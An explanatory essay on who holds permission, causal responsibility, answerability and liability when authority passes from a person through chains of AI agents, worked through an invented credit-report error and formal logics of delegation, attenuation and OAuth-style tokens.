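# Responsibility for harm when authority passes from people through chains of AI agents

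## What a chain of delegation is, and the four questions it raises

In a chain of delegation, one party gives work to a second, the second gives part of it to a third, and so on. Builders, law firms and armies have long used such chains, and AI agents now form them too. A manager gives a job to one agent, which splits it and passes pieces to others. The last agent may change somebody's credit record or bank balance, although no person chose that act. If the act does harm, people will want to know who had permission to act, who caused the harm, who must answer for it and who must pay.

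### Agents, tools and credentials

No single definition of an AI agent is generally accepted. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority, notes that one report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists about ten definitions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* settles on systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy and use tools to reach a goal. Here, "AI agent" means a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. A system that drafts a rent reminder, looks up the tenant's address and sends the letter meets this definition, but a chatbot that only drafts the reminder does not. In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on another's behalf, and calling a program an agent does not make it one in that sense.

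A tool is any software the agent can call to affect or consult something outside the model, such as a database, a mail server or a payment service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The paper treats the tool call as the moment that matters for security, because that is when a plan becomes an action in the world.

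Most tools worth protecting require a credential: a piece of data, usually with a digital signature, that shows what authority its holder has. Authority is the power to make a request that the receiving system will accept as permitted, and the scope of a grant of authority is the set of actions, objects, amounts and times it covers. Checking a credential involves two steps that people often confuse: authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which establishes whether that party may do this particular thing. An agent can pass the first check and fail the second, and as Surapani and colleagues point out, it can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. Sharing credentials adds another problem, because when several agents use one account, their actions look alike in the logs. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that security staff have warned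 against sharing credentials since passwords began.

### Why agents pass work on

The agent that divides a task is the orchestrator, and an agent that receives part of it is a sub-agent. Each handover, or hop, is from a delegator to a delegate, so an agent in the middle of a chain is the delegate in one hop and the delegator in the next.

Developers first had agents delegate work because a language model can hold only so much text in view at once, and side tasks use up that space. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, says that every file the agent reads stays in view, which slows it down and raises the bill. A sub-agent can do a side task in a separate workspace, often with fewer tools, and send back a summary. Several sub-agents can also work at once.

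Delegating to sub-agents does not always improve results. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, ran eight leading models with and without sub-agents on 166 workplace tasks, 89 of which they had judged worth splitting. Most of the open-source models did better and finished faster with sub-agents, but cost more to run. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse with sub-agents. A likely reason, given by Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *When to Use Subagents*, is that sub-agents help when a task divides into loosely connected parts, while a single agent often handles tightly connected work better. Some handoffs in real chains therefore probably serve no purpose, and each one is another place where an error can enter. Anthropic acknowledges in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) that critical details often disappear or get summarised away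 after several handoffs through an orchestrator.

Chains also cross company boundaries. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, gives agents a common way to communicate across them. As Rijo (2026) describes it in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, one agent fetches a machine-readable card that lists another's skills, proves its identity, and sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task and returns the result later. The first agent sees only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Engineers at the data company Eon, who have used A2A, say they would choose it again. But they report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that it does not carry the identity of the person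 who asked, or enough information about an answer's source for a second person to check it.

### The letting agency

In an invented example, Mara, a manager at a letting agency, authorizes an orchestrator agent, A, to read the rent ledger, send reminders to tenants, and report tenants in arrears to a credit bureau. This authority lasts until Friday and allows at most 40 reports. A keeps the task of sending reminders and delegates the reading and reporting to a second agent, B, with a limit of 20 reports. B reads the ledger and delegates the reporting to a third agent, C, with a limit of 10. The letting agency runs A and B, while an outside company runs C.

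| Holder | Receives authority from | May do | Reports at most | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mara | read the ledger, send reminders, report tenants in arrears | 40 | Friday |
| B | A | read the ledger, report tenants in arrears | 20 | Friday |
| C | B | report tenants in arrears | 10 | Friday |

The ledger lists two tenants with the same name. One is in arrears, and the other, Tom, owes nothing. B confuses them and sends C a record that combines the first tenant's debt with Tom's personal details. C files the report before Friday and within its limit of ten, and the bureau accepts it. A lender sees the entry and refuses Tom a loan, which costs him €6,000.

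The chain has three hops, from Mara to A, from A to B, and from B to C. Mara is the user, the person who gives an agent its task. The letting agency is the deployer of A and B, meaning it puts them into service, and the outside company is the deployer of C. Developers built the models and the agents. Authority narrowed at every hop and nobody broke a numerical limit, yet Tom lost the loan.

### Task, permission and duty

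To delegate can mean to hand over a task, a permission or a duty. A task is a piece of work, such as reporting this week's late payers. A permission is authority to act. A duty is an obligation to somebody to see that something happens, or happens properly.

Tasks, permissions and duties need not be passed on together. If A had told B to file reports but had given it no credential, B would have had a task without permission, and the bureau would have rejected its requests. If B had given C a credential but no names, C would have had permission but nothing to do. Duties are different because a party that gives one to someone else usually still has it. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) allows a party who is responsible for an action to meet that responsibility by ordering someone else to perform it, but the first party keeps some responsibility for the result. Mara's employer,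 for example, can have C file the reports, but it still owes its tenants accurate ones.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about software. Delegation requires someone to assign authority and responsibility as well as split a task into parts, and current systems often skip that assignment. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a finance assistant with access to customer transactions that asks a second agent to summarise them. The second agent now works on customer records although no policy ever granted it access. The first agent handed over the task openly and the access only implicitly, and nobody assigned a duty. The article's author is developing a protocol to close this gap and so has some interest in making it look wide, but Eon's engineers, who had no such product to promote,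 made a similar complaint.

### Four questions about Tom's loss

The question "who is responsible?" can have several answers at once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a drunken sea captain who lost his ship, and *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four senses in which the captain was responsible. He had role responsibility because his post put him in charge of the ship's safety, causal responsibility because his conduct caused the loss, liability responsibility because he had to bear the penalty in court, and capacity responsibility because he was sane enough to control what he did. With software, permission has to be added to the list, because a permission check is often the only thing that can stop an agent from carrying out its plan.

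Did C have permission to report Tom? The provisional answer is no. Mara's grant covered tenants in arrears, and Tom was not in arrears, so under the wording of the grant nobody in the chain had authority to report him. But a program that checked C's credential would probably have let the report through, because the kind of action, the count and the date were all in order. The bureau had good reason to accept the report, since it could not see the ledger that recorded whether Tom owed rent.

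The question of cause has too many answers. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. B's confusion, C's filing, Mara's original grant and the lender's decision to rely on the entry all contributed, because Tom would have had his loan if any one of them had been absent. B's confusion seems to explain the harm best, and C's filing was the last step inside the chain. A2A lets a remote agent pause a task and ask for more information, but C had received what looked like a complete record and couldn't check it against the ledger, because B had delegated the reporting without giving C access to the ledger. Limiting access this way is good security practice, but it also removed a chance to notice the error.

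Answerability is the duty to explain an outcome and accept consequences for it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every delegate answer for the whole of the task it accepted, even if a subcontractor fails. Under that rule, C answers to B, B to A, and A to Mara. But while B can produce a log, it has no job, money or reputation to lose in the way a person does, so someone else must answer in its place. For now, we can assume that the letting agency must answer to Tom, and that the outside company must explain to the agency what C did. Some philosophers doubt that a suitable person can always be found, a worry known as the responsibility gap.

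The remaining question is who is liable for the €6,000. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and Tomašev and colleagues would derive it from the chain of contracts, with a delegator who suffers a loss claiming from its direct delegate, who claims from the next one down. This works for losses inside the chain, but Tom is outside it. He has no contract with C's operator, and may have no contract with anyone that covers credit reports, so his claim has to rest on some other part of the law. Provisionally, he would turn first to the letting agency. The agency could then try to recover the money from the outside company, but probably with little success, since the error arose in an agent that the agency itself runs.

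Small changes to the story can change the answers to some of the questions but not others. Suppose B makes no mistake and Tom really is a month behind, because his employer paid him late. C's report is then fully within the authority Mara granted, but Tom still loses the loan, so the act is permitted and harmful. Or suppose C files an eleventh report, about a tenant who does owe rent and never applies for credit. B still has room under its limit of 20, and Mara would not have minded, but C had authority for only ten reports, so the act is forbidden even though it harms nobody. The outside company may have to explain it, but nobody has to pay anything.

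A party can also contribute to a harm without being to blame for it. Suppose the outside company had tested C thoroughly and had no reason to doubt what B sent. Its agent's filing still contributed to Tom's loss, but it is hard to see what the company did wrong. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a formula that accounts for this. For each harm, it gives every party a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much the party contributed and whether it could reasonably have foreseen the result. The outside company's weight would be close to zero. Any remainder goes to institutions that had the power to close the gap, for instance through standards or compensation schemes, and failed to. People would still have to agree on what a company in that position should have foreseen, which is the hard part.

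A party can be liable without being at fault if it has promised to accept liability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at certain points in a long chain, an agent should either stop and ask the human for fresh authority or take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain. If the firm that supplies A had agreed to take on that liability, and its promise covered outsiders like Tom, it would owe him €6,000 even though A had worked perfectly.

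Computer scientists know how to treat only the first of the four questions formally. They can write Mara's grant and the later handovers as premises and check whether they prove that C's request is permitted. Security engineers hope such work will provide more than a yes or no. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a NIST project to find ways to trace an agent's action to the software identity that performed it, and from there to the human authority that delegated the permission. In Tom's case that trace would run from C through B and A to Mara. Even if it were accurate at every step, it would show who gave what to whom, but not that B had confused two tenants or whether the letting agency should have foreseen the mistake. The question is whether, and how far, a formal account of who had permission to act can help settle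 who caused the harm, who must answer for it and who must pay.

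## How logics of authority prove that a request is permitted

The credit bureau has never dealt with Mara. It receives a few signed messages from programs and has to decide, from these and what it already believes, whether to enter C's report on Tom. Computer scientists faced a version of this problem around 1990. A user at a workstation asked a file server on another machine to delete a file, and the request arrived through several computers that the server had no reason to trust equally.

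A group at Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, and the University of Edinburgh answered with a small logic. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues give the mathematics in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993). Lampson, Abadi and colleagues describe a working system built on it in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, first presented in 1991. In this logic, the bureau permits a request by proving it, using fixed rules, from the messages it has checked and the policies it has adopted.

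### Says, speaks for and controls

A principal is any party that can count as the source of a statement, such as a person, a program, a machine or an encryption key. P and Q stand for any principals, and s and t for any statements. The sign ⊃ means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ≡ means "exactly when", and ⇒ means "speaks for".

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | ((P says s) ∧ (P says (s ⊃ t))) ⊃ (P says t) | P says whatever follows from what P says. |
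| Speaks for | (Q ⇒ P) ⊃ ((Q says s) ⊃ (P says s)) | If Q speaks for P, then P says anything that Q says. |
| Controls | ((P controls s) ∧ (P says s)) ⊃ s | If P controls s and P says s, then s holds. |
| Handoff | (P says (Q ⇒ P)) ⊃ (Q ⇒ P) | If P says that Q speaks for P, then Q does. |
| Joint statement | ((P ∧ Q) says s) ≡ ((P says s) ∧ (Q says s)) | P and Q jointly say only what each of them says. |
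| Quoting | ((Q quoting P) says s) ≡ (Q says (P says s)) | Q quoting P says s when Q says that P says s. |
| Delegation | ((Q serves P) ∧ ((Q quoting P) says s)) ⊃ ((Q for P) says s) | If Q is P's delegate and quotes P as saying s, then Q, acting for P, says s. |

A statement s can be a fact, such as "Tom is in arrears", or a request, such as "enter this report". The notation does not distinguish them, and a request amounts to the claim that something should happen. Lampson and colleagues point out that P may never have seen s. "P says s" means that P is responsible for s, or that others may proceed as though P had uttered it. A proof can therefore contain the line "Mara says: report Tom" even if Mara has never heard of Tom.

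The bureau relies heavily on "speaks for" because it never hears from Mara directly. It receives a message whose signature checks out under some key, K, which gives it the premise "K says s". To attribute s to Mara, it also needs "K ⇒ Mara", meaning that K speaks for Mara. It accepts this statement because it is signed by a certification authority whose key the bureau already knows and which it trusts on such matters. The bureau can then treat anything K says, including s, as said by Mara.

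"Controls" expresses trust on one subject. "P controls s" abbreviates "(P says s) ⊃ s", which means that if P says s, then s is true. An access control list, a server's record of who may do what, becomes a set of statements of this form.

The handoff rule lets a principal P appoint another principal, Q, to speak for it. Lampson and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that Q could get the same result by asking P to repeat each statement, provided that P is competent and within reach. They admit in a footnote that the general rule is too powerful. Suppose P is a group, such as "agents of the letting agency", and every member speaks for the group. Any member can then make an outsider speak for the group too, simply by declaring it in the group's name. Abadi and colleagues leave the rule out of their axioms for this reason. A system can still assume it for particular principals, as the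 bureau will have to do for Mara.

### Acting for someone else

With handoff alone, if Mara says that A speaks for her, A says that B speaks for A, and B says that C speaks for B, then C speaks for Mara. When C says "report Tom", the rules allow the bureau to conclude that Mara says it, but that conclusion doesn't mention A, B or C.

The loss matters as soon as one agent works for several people. *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains* (Howell and Kotz, 1999) describes a machine that Alice and Bob both use and that speaks for each of them. Bob asks it to open a file that only Alice may read. The file server receives the machine's request, infers that Alice is making it, and opens the file. C would be in the same position if the outside company hired it out to forty letting agencies. A report that C filed for one agency would also count as a statement by the managers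 of the other thirty-nine.

Quoting solves part of this problem. If C says "Mara says: report Tom", nobody will mistake the report for another manager's. But anyone can quote anyone, and Lampson and colleagues warn that the quoter may be mistaken or lying.

The compound principal "Q for P" is Q quoting P, plus evidence that P made Q its delegate. To define it, Abadi and colleagues imagine a delegation server, D, that vouches for delegates, and they treat "Q for P" as Q and D jointly quoting P. "Q serves P" means that whenever Q quotes P as saying something, D does too, and P delegates to Q by declaring that Q serves P. D doesn't have to exist, and they suggest it may be better if it doesn't, since an imaginary server can't be attacked.

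In the working system, the delegate Q must also issue its own statement accepting the delegation before it can make statements as "Q for P", because those statements carry the authority of both parties and Q should not add its own by accident. For C, this would mean a signed acceptance from the outside company's agent, separate from B's grant.

Nesting the operator represents the whole chain as C for (B for (A for Mara)), so the bureau can let its decision depend on anyone in the chain. In two examples from Abadi and colleagues, a file server may refuse a user's request if it comes through a workstation known to be malicious. It may also give a user and a trusted machine together more access than the user has alone, by letting the machine read a program that the user may run but not read. Similarly, the bureau could accept reports from Mara's agents in general but refuse any that passed through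 a company with a bad record.

The placement of the brackets also affects the meaning. "C for (B for A)" implies "(C for B) for A", but the reverse does not hold, because in the second form C need not have checked that B is A's delegate, or even that A exists.

### The bureau's proof

Let r stand for "enter the report that Tom is in arrears". Suppose the bureau has already traced every key to its owner and will accept r from this chain only if Tom is in arrears. The bureau cannot see the ledger, but B can, so the bureau relies on B for that fact. C forwards B's signed record along with its own request. Let X stand for "A for Mara", Y for "B for X" and Z for "C for Y", so that Z is the full chain.

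| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P controls (Q serves P), where P is Mara, X or Y | bureau's policy: each may appoint its own delegate |
| 2 | Mara says (A serves Mara) | Mara's signed grant |
| 3 | A serves Mara | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (A quoting Mara) says (B serves X) | A's signed grant |
| 5 | X says (B serves X) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | B serves X | lines 1 and 5 |
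| 7 | (B quoting X) says (C serves Y) | B's signed grant |
| 8 | Y says (C serves Y) | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | C serves Y | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | (C quoting Y) says r | C's request |
| 11 | Z says r | lines 9 and 10 |
| 12 | B says (Tom is in arrears) | B's signed record |
| 13 | B controls (Tom is in arrears) | bureau's policy: **trust in B's facts enters here** |
| 14 | Tom is in arrears | lines 12 and 13 |
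| 15 | (Tom is in arrears) ⊃ (Z controls r) | bureau's policy |
| 16 | Z controls r | lines 14 and 15 |
| 17 | r | lines 11 and 16 |

Lines 2 to 9 follow the pattern that Abadi and colleagues set out for a user and two machines, with one more hop. At each hop a delegator appoints a delegate, and the bureau believes the appointment because of line 1. In line 5, for example, the delegation rule turns "A quoting Mara" into "A for Mara", because A has quoted Mara and line 3 shows that A serves her. Line 17 is the request itself, now proved, and the bureau enters the report.

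Every step is valid, but line 14 is false. Line 13, which is short for "if B says that Tom is in arrears, then he is", is also false, because B said that Tom was in arrears and he wasn't. The rules guarantee a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and they provide no way to check that. In practice the bureau would have adopted line 13 as a general policy about every tenant on the agency's books, perhaps after years without an error.

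The premises in lines 1 and 15 also express trust, the first in each party to choose its delegate and the second in the chain to make the report once the condition is met. But the error got through because of line 13. If the bureau had accepted arrears only on a statement signed by the ledger system itself, with the tenant's address as well as the name, line 14 would have had no support, because the ledger never recorded a debt against Tom's address. The bureau would then have refused the report.

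The provisional answer on permission was that nobody in the chain had authority to report Tom, yet the bureau has a correct proof that it may accept C's request. Both can be true because the authority depends on the state of Tom's account, while the proof depends on what the bureau believed about it.

The proof leaves out the deadline and the limit of ten reports. Abadi and colleagues exclude time from their logic. Lampson and colleagues handle it informally, by letting a conclusion last only as long as its shortest-lived premise, which here expires on Friday. Something outside the logic would have to count the reports.

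The condition about arrears also belongs to Mara's grant, but the proof puts it in line 15, among the bureau's policies. The calculus tends to put limits there because Mara can delegate only all her authority, or all the authority she has under a role such as "Mara as debt reporter", and what the role may do depends on lists that other people keep. Two later logics let the delegator write the limits.

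### Limits on depth, and approval by several parties

Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, in *Delegation Logic* (2003), had in mind open networks, where the party that makes a request and the party that decides on it may be strangers. They thought the older calculus too coarse, because it delegates everything at once. In their language a delegation names the kind of statement it covers and a depth, which is the number of steps the authority may travel. Depth 1 forbids the delegate to pass it on, depth 2 allows one further step, and an asterisk allows any number. Mara might write the first of these lines, and her agents the other two:

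```
Mara delegates report(?t)^2 to A.
A delegates report(?t)^* to B.
B delegates report(?t)^* to C.
```

Here ?t stands for any tenant. If B says report(Tom), the statement counts as A's and then as Mara's. If C says it, it counts as B's and as A's, but not as Mara's, because her delegation would have needed depth 3. The bureau's trust in Mara is also a delegation and would need depth 4.

It is doubtful that a lower limit would have helped Tom. B would have filed the report itself, with the same mistake in it.

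Researchers disagree about whether to limit the number of steps in a chain of delegation. In SPKI, a scheme for certificates that grant permissions, a certificate can only allow or forbid further delegation. Its designers argued that nobody can predict the right depth, and that limiting depth does not limit the number of delegates at each level. Li and colleagues reply that whether the depth can be predicted depends on the application. They add that trust does not automatically carry over from one person to the next. Bob may trust Carl to judge who has good credit without trusting him to choose other judges, and a depth limit of 1 lets Bob express this.

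Howell and Kotz would drop even the yes-or-no control on delegation. They argue that a user who needs help but may not delegate will share a key, or set up a program that signs whatever the helper sends, and the helper will then be missing from the record. The objection also applies to agents. If B could not delegate, C could still prepare the reports for B to sign, and the bureau would see only B.

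Delegation Logic can also require approval by k out of n parties. In an example from the paper, a shop trusts a bank's credit ratings, and the bank gives a good rating to anyone for whom two of three named card companies vouch. Carl brings statements from two of the three and gets his order. David also brings two, but one comes from a company that isn't on the list, and the shop declines. The bureau could protect tenants the same way:

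```
Bureau delegates inArrears(?t)^1 to
    threshold(2, [B, Ledger, Accountant]).
```

Only B says that Tom is in arrears, so the bureau does not believe it. But this protection depends on the approvers working independently. If the accountant signs whatever B sends, the report has two approvals and goes through. The logic cannot express whether each approver it counts looked at the ledger.

The language can also describe approvers instead of listing them. A bank can require approval from any two cashiers, and the bank's own statements determine who is a cashier, so the policy doesn't have to change when the staff does. But if a company requires approval from one manager and one accountant, a single person who is both satisfies the rule. Preventing this would require a form of negation that this version of the language leaves out.

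Mara has a better way to keep the outside company out than a depth limit, again adapted from an example in the paper. She creates a temporary key and delegates to A and the key jointly, so any later delegate needs the support of both. She then has the key delegate only to agents that the letting agency certifies as its own. This admits B but excludes C, however freely A and B delegate.

### Grants that cover only some statements

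Howell and Kotz (2000), in *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, keep the older calculus and put the limit inside "speaks for". "Q speaks for P regarding T" means that P says whatever Q says, provided the statement is in the set T. Mara can therefore write the restriction herself. Under the older calculus, every firm that receives her agents' requests would have had to add a new role to its list. She can also set a deadline of Friday, because each request includes the time at which it is to take effect and T can exclude requests with later times. Along a chain, C is guaranteed to speak for Mara only on statements that all three grants cover.

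Howell and Kotz define "speaks for" precisely using possible worlds, the standard device in logics of belief. Each principal leaves certain worlds open, and says whatever is true in all of them. Two worlds match if they agree on every statement in T. Q speaks for P regarding T if every world that P leaves open matches one that Q leaves open. This definition has several consequences that a manager writing a grant would not expect.

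Under this definition, an agent with authority over a statement also has authority over its opposite. Two worlds that agree on whether Tom is in arrears also agree on whether he isn't, so a grant that covers one statement covers the other. If the agency lets B speak for it on "Tom is in arrears", B can also declare in the agency's name that Tom is not in arrears. A manager might well want an agent that can flag debts but not clear them, which this definition doesn't allow.

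The result is worse if B says both. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so by the consequence rule a principal that contradicts itself says everything. Since the grant covers both statements, the agency also says both, and therefore says "evict every tenant", although the grant concerned a single debt. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent that confuses Tom with his namesake, as B did, could easily sign both statements.

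Howell and Kotz see three ways to avoid this problem. The first is to give up the consequence rule, but then the logic could hardly reason about what principals say. The second is to ban negations from grants and use a weaker version of "speaks for". The third is to stop principals from contradicting themselves, which is generally hard to enforce across a network but easy if principals have no way to write "not". SPKI avoids the problem because its permissions have no negation, and Howell and Kotz warn against adding it.

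Separate grants do not combine into a broader one. Suppose B speaks for A regarding "Tom is in arrears" and, under a second grant, regarding "Tom's namesake is in arrears". If B says that exactly one of the two men is in arrears, it does not follow that A says so, because neither grant covers a statement that links them. It would follow if a single grant covered both original statements. In Tom's case, B's statement might have alerted somebody to the mix-up.

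Finally, a grant restricted to certain statements may not cover quotations of them. If B speaks for A regarding "report Tom", it does not follow that B quoting Mara speaks for A quoting Mara on the same subject, because "Mara says: report Tom" is a different statement. To cover such quotations, the grant has to list them. This is awkward for chains of agents because quoting keeps the intermediaries visible, so a manager who wants both narrow grants and a fully named chain has to anticipate who will quote whom.

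### What each logic can express and decide

| Logic | What it expresses best | What it lacks | Deciding a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus of 1993 | who acts for whom, in order | limits inside a grant, except through roles | impossible in general, fast for a restricted form |
| Delegation Logic | limits by subject and depth, k-out-of-n approval, trust in strangers | compound principals such as "C for B", negation | feasible by design |
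| Restricted "speaks for" | limits by subject and time | authority over a statement without its opposite | impossible in general, feasible for SPKI's part of it |

Abadi and colleagues show that the calculus is so expressive that no algorithm can decide, for every formula about principals, whether it is valid. Access control uses simpler formulas, but combining joint statements with quoting can still make the time needed grow exponentially. They therefore propose a restricted form, in which each entry on an access control list is a chain such as "C for B for A for Mara", or several such chains jointly. A short algorithm compares the request with the entry, position by position, and they prove that it grants exactly the requests it should under their standard model.

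The two chains must have the same length, so if B passes the work through an extra sub-agent, the bureau refuses the request unless the entry explicitly allows repeated steps. Such a list also cannot include a condition like the one in line 15, so the bureau would have to determine by some other means whether Tom was in arrears before consulting the list.

Li and colleagues made speed a requirement from the start. They translate each policy into an ordinary logic program, a set of if-then rules for which good software already exists. For a policy of N symbols that has no thresholds and whose largest finite depth is D, the size of the translation grows at most in proportion to N³D², and they expect D to stay below five. But the conclusions don't identify intermediaries. The program tracks how many steps a statement has travelled while it works out the answer, then discards the number. "Mara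 says report(Tom)" looks the same whether Mara said it herself or C said it three steps away, so anyone who wants to know who said it must keep the credentials used in the proof.

Restricted "speaks for" includes the older calculus as a special case, so it is also undecidable. SPKI's procedure handles a small part of the logic, and Howell and Kotz argue that it grants only requests that the logic supports.

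The requester can do some of the work. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, as Lampson and colleagues observe. C could gather the grants and arrange them into the seventeen lines, and the bureau would only have to confirm that each line follows and that it accepts the premises.

### What a proof establishes

In all three logics, a successful proof shows that the receiver may act on the request if the premises hold. Lampson and colleagues claimed little more for their theory. It makes people state their assumptions about trust and work out the consequences, and if they dislike the result, they can trace what went wrong and change it. For Tom's report, the trace ends at line 13, and the bureau could change its policy the next morning.

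Finding the premise that failed does not show which party failed. B may have compared addresses and been misled by a typing error in the ledger, it may have skipped the comparison, or an intruder may have tampered with B. In each case B says that Tom is in arrears, and the seventeen lines are identical. The language has no symbol for how a principal came to say something, so it cannot record whether anyone took care.

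It also has no symbol for causes. Line 14 follows from line 12, but that is a relation between statements, and the harm came about through events. The proof leaves out one of those events, the lender's decision to rely on the entry, and gives Mara's grant the same standing as B's false record.

These logics also can't express duties, so they can't express that someone was at fault for failing to do what they ought to have done. "Z controls r" gives the bureau grounds to accept the report, but it doesn't settle whether C should have asked for a second identifier before filing, or whether the bureau owed Tom a check of its own. Other logics add operators for responsibility. In logics of authority, the word comes up only in the explanation of "says". Plain handoff makes Mara responsible for "report Tom" in that sense, which means only that the request carries her authority.

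## Attenuation: how authority is made to shrink at each handover

Mara let A file 40 reports, A let B file 20, and B let C file 10. The logics of authority can represent these grants, but they don't stop B from letting C file 50. Security engineers use the term "attenuation" for the rule that a delegate's authority can be no wider than the delegator's. Some systems enforce this rule with tokens whose permissions can only be narrowed, and others use a central check. The choice between these methods matters most when Mara changes her mind halfway through the week.

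### Ordering scopes and intersecting grants

Suppose a scope S has three parts: a set P of permitted actions, a maximum number n of reports, and an expiry time t. Another scope S′ is at or below S, written S′ ≤ S, when P′ ⊆ P, n′ ≤ n and t′ ≤ t. All three conditions must hold, so some pairs of scopes cannot be ordered. For example, permission to read the ledger until Friday is neither above nor below permission to file reports until Thursday.

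A handover is valid if the delegate's scope lies at or below the delegator's. A holder's effective authority is the intersection of every grant on the path from the person at the start:

S ⊓ S′ = (P ∩ P′, min(n, n′), min(t, t′))

Suppose Mara's job lets her read the ledger, correct it, send reminders and file reports, with no limit on numbers and no expiry date.

| Holder | Actions | Reports | Until |
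|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | read, correct, remind, report | no limit | no expiry |
| A | Mara's actions ∩ {read, remind, report} = {read, remind, report} | 40 | Friday |
| B | A's actions ∩ {read, report} = {read, report} | min(40, 20) = 20 | Friday |
| C | B's actions ∩ {report} = {report} | min(40, 20, 10) = 10 | Friday |

Every handover here is valid, so each holder's effective authority equals the grant it received. Suppose B instead offers C 30 reports until Saturday. The handover fails because 30 exceeds B's limit of 20 and Saturday is past the Friday deadline. A check against only Mara's original grant would have missed the excess reports, since she allowed 40.

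A system can reject B's grant, which alerts B to its mistake. It can also accept the grant and enforce the intersection, which gives C 20 reports until Friday. C may then plan for 30 reports and discover the real limit only when it attempts the twenty-first.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) takes the second approach. Software outside the agents gives each delegate only the permissions that fall within both its delegator's scope and the scope for its own role. The scope also lists forbidden combinations of actions. These bans accumulate along the chain, so no later agent can lift one.

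Numerical limits need more care, because agents use them up. If B may file 20 reports, it could file 15 itself and let C file ten. The handover is valid because ten is less than 20, but together they could file 25. B's limit holds only if somebody keeps a running count for B and everyone below it. With that count, C can file only five reports after B's 15, even though its grant allows ten. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never grows from one hop to the next, but the proof depends on such a count, because each delegate has to start from what its delegator has already used.

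### Tokens that any holder can restrict

The intersection can be built into the credential. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that lets any holder add restrictions, called caveats, but lets nobody remove them. The token relies on the standard function HMAC, written here as H(k, m), which takes a secret key k and a message m and returns a short string. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the correct string for a message, and the string does not reveal the key.

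For the credit bureau, the construction would work like this:

1. The bureau chooses a secret key K and a random label n, and computes s₀ = H(K, n). It gives Mara n and s₀, which together let her file reports for the agency.
2. Mara writes the caveat r₁, "at most 40 reports, until Friday", and computes s₁ = H(s₀, r₁). She gives A the label, the caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀.
3. A writes r₂, "at most 20 reports", computes s₂ = H(s₁, r₂), and gives B the label, both caveats and s₂.
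4. B writes r₃, "at most 10 reports", computes s₃ = H(s₂, r₃), and gives C the label, all three caveats and s₃.
5. C sends all of this to the bureau with its report. The bureau uses n to find K, recomputes the strings in order and compares the last one with C's. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

Each string serves as the key for the next step. C holds s₃, so it can add a fourth caveat, but removing the third would require s₂, which C cannot work out from s₃. If C changes "40" to "400" in the first caveat, the bureau's recomputed string no longer matches. If B writes "at most 30 reports", A's limit of 20 still applies because it is still in the token.

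Nobody has to contact the bureau between the first step and the last, and the computation is fast. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA public-key signature took 458.

Macaroons have several limitations. Only the bureau can verify the token, because verification requires K, and anyone who knew K could also rewrite the caveats. Anyone who copies C's token can use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or network address. The caveats don't record who added them, so the bureau can see that somebody cut the limit from 40 to 20, but not that A did it. Macaroons also have no formal standard, as Madden (2024) notes in a set of slides.

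A caveat can also require evidence from a third party, so Mara could require a fresh proof from the ledger system for every report. A check like this would have stopped Tom's report. Her caveat would contain two encrypted copies of a new key, one readable by the ledger system and the other by the bureau. C would send the first copy to the ledger system with the tenant's name and address. If the ledger showed a debt at that address, the ledger system would use the key to issue a short-lived proof for that tenant only, and the bureau would check the proof with its own copy of the key. C could get its record checked this way without permission to read the ledger.

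The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each holder signs a narrower token for the next delegate and ties it to that delegate's key. The bureau can then verify the chain without having issued the first token, and a thief who copies the tokens also needs C's private key to use them.

### Token exchange and the list of actors

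Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a person's account without learning the password. An authorization server issues the program an access token that lists what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) describes how a program can trade one token for another. After C receives a token from B, it sends that token to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use at the bureau. C can specify the scope it wants and identify itself as the party that will act.

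The server may issue a token that identifies only Mara, in which case the bureau cannot tell C from her. The standard calls this impersonation. Or the server may add an "act" claim, a field that identifies who is acting for her. Nested claims record the earlier actors, with the latest on the outside. Leaving out the expiry time and some other fields, C's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "mara@agency.example",
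  "scope": "report",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-B",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
    }
  }
}
```

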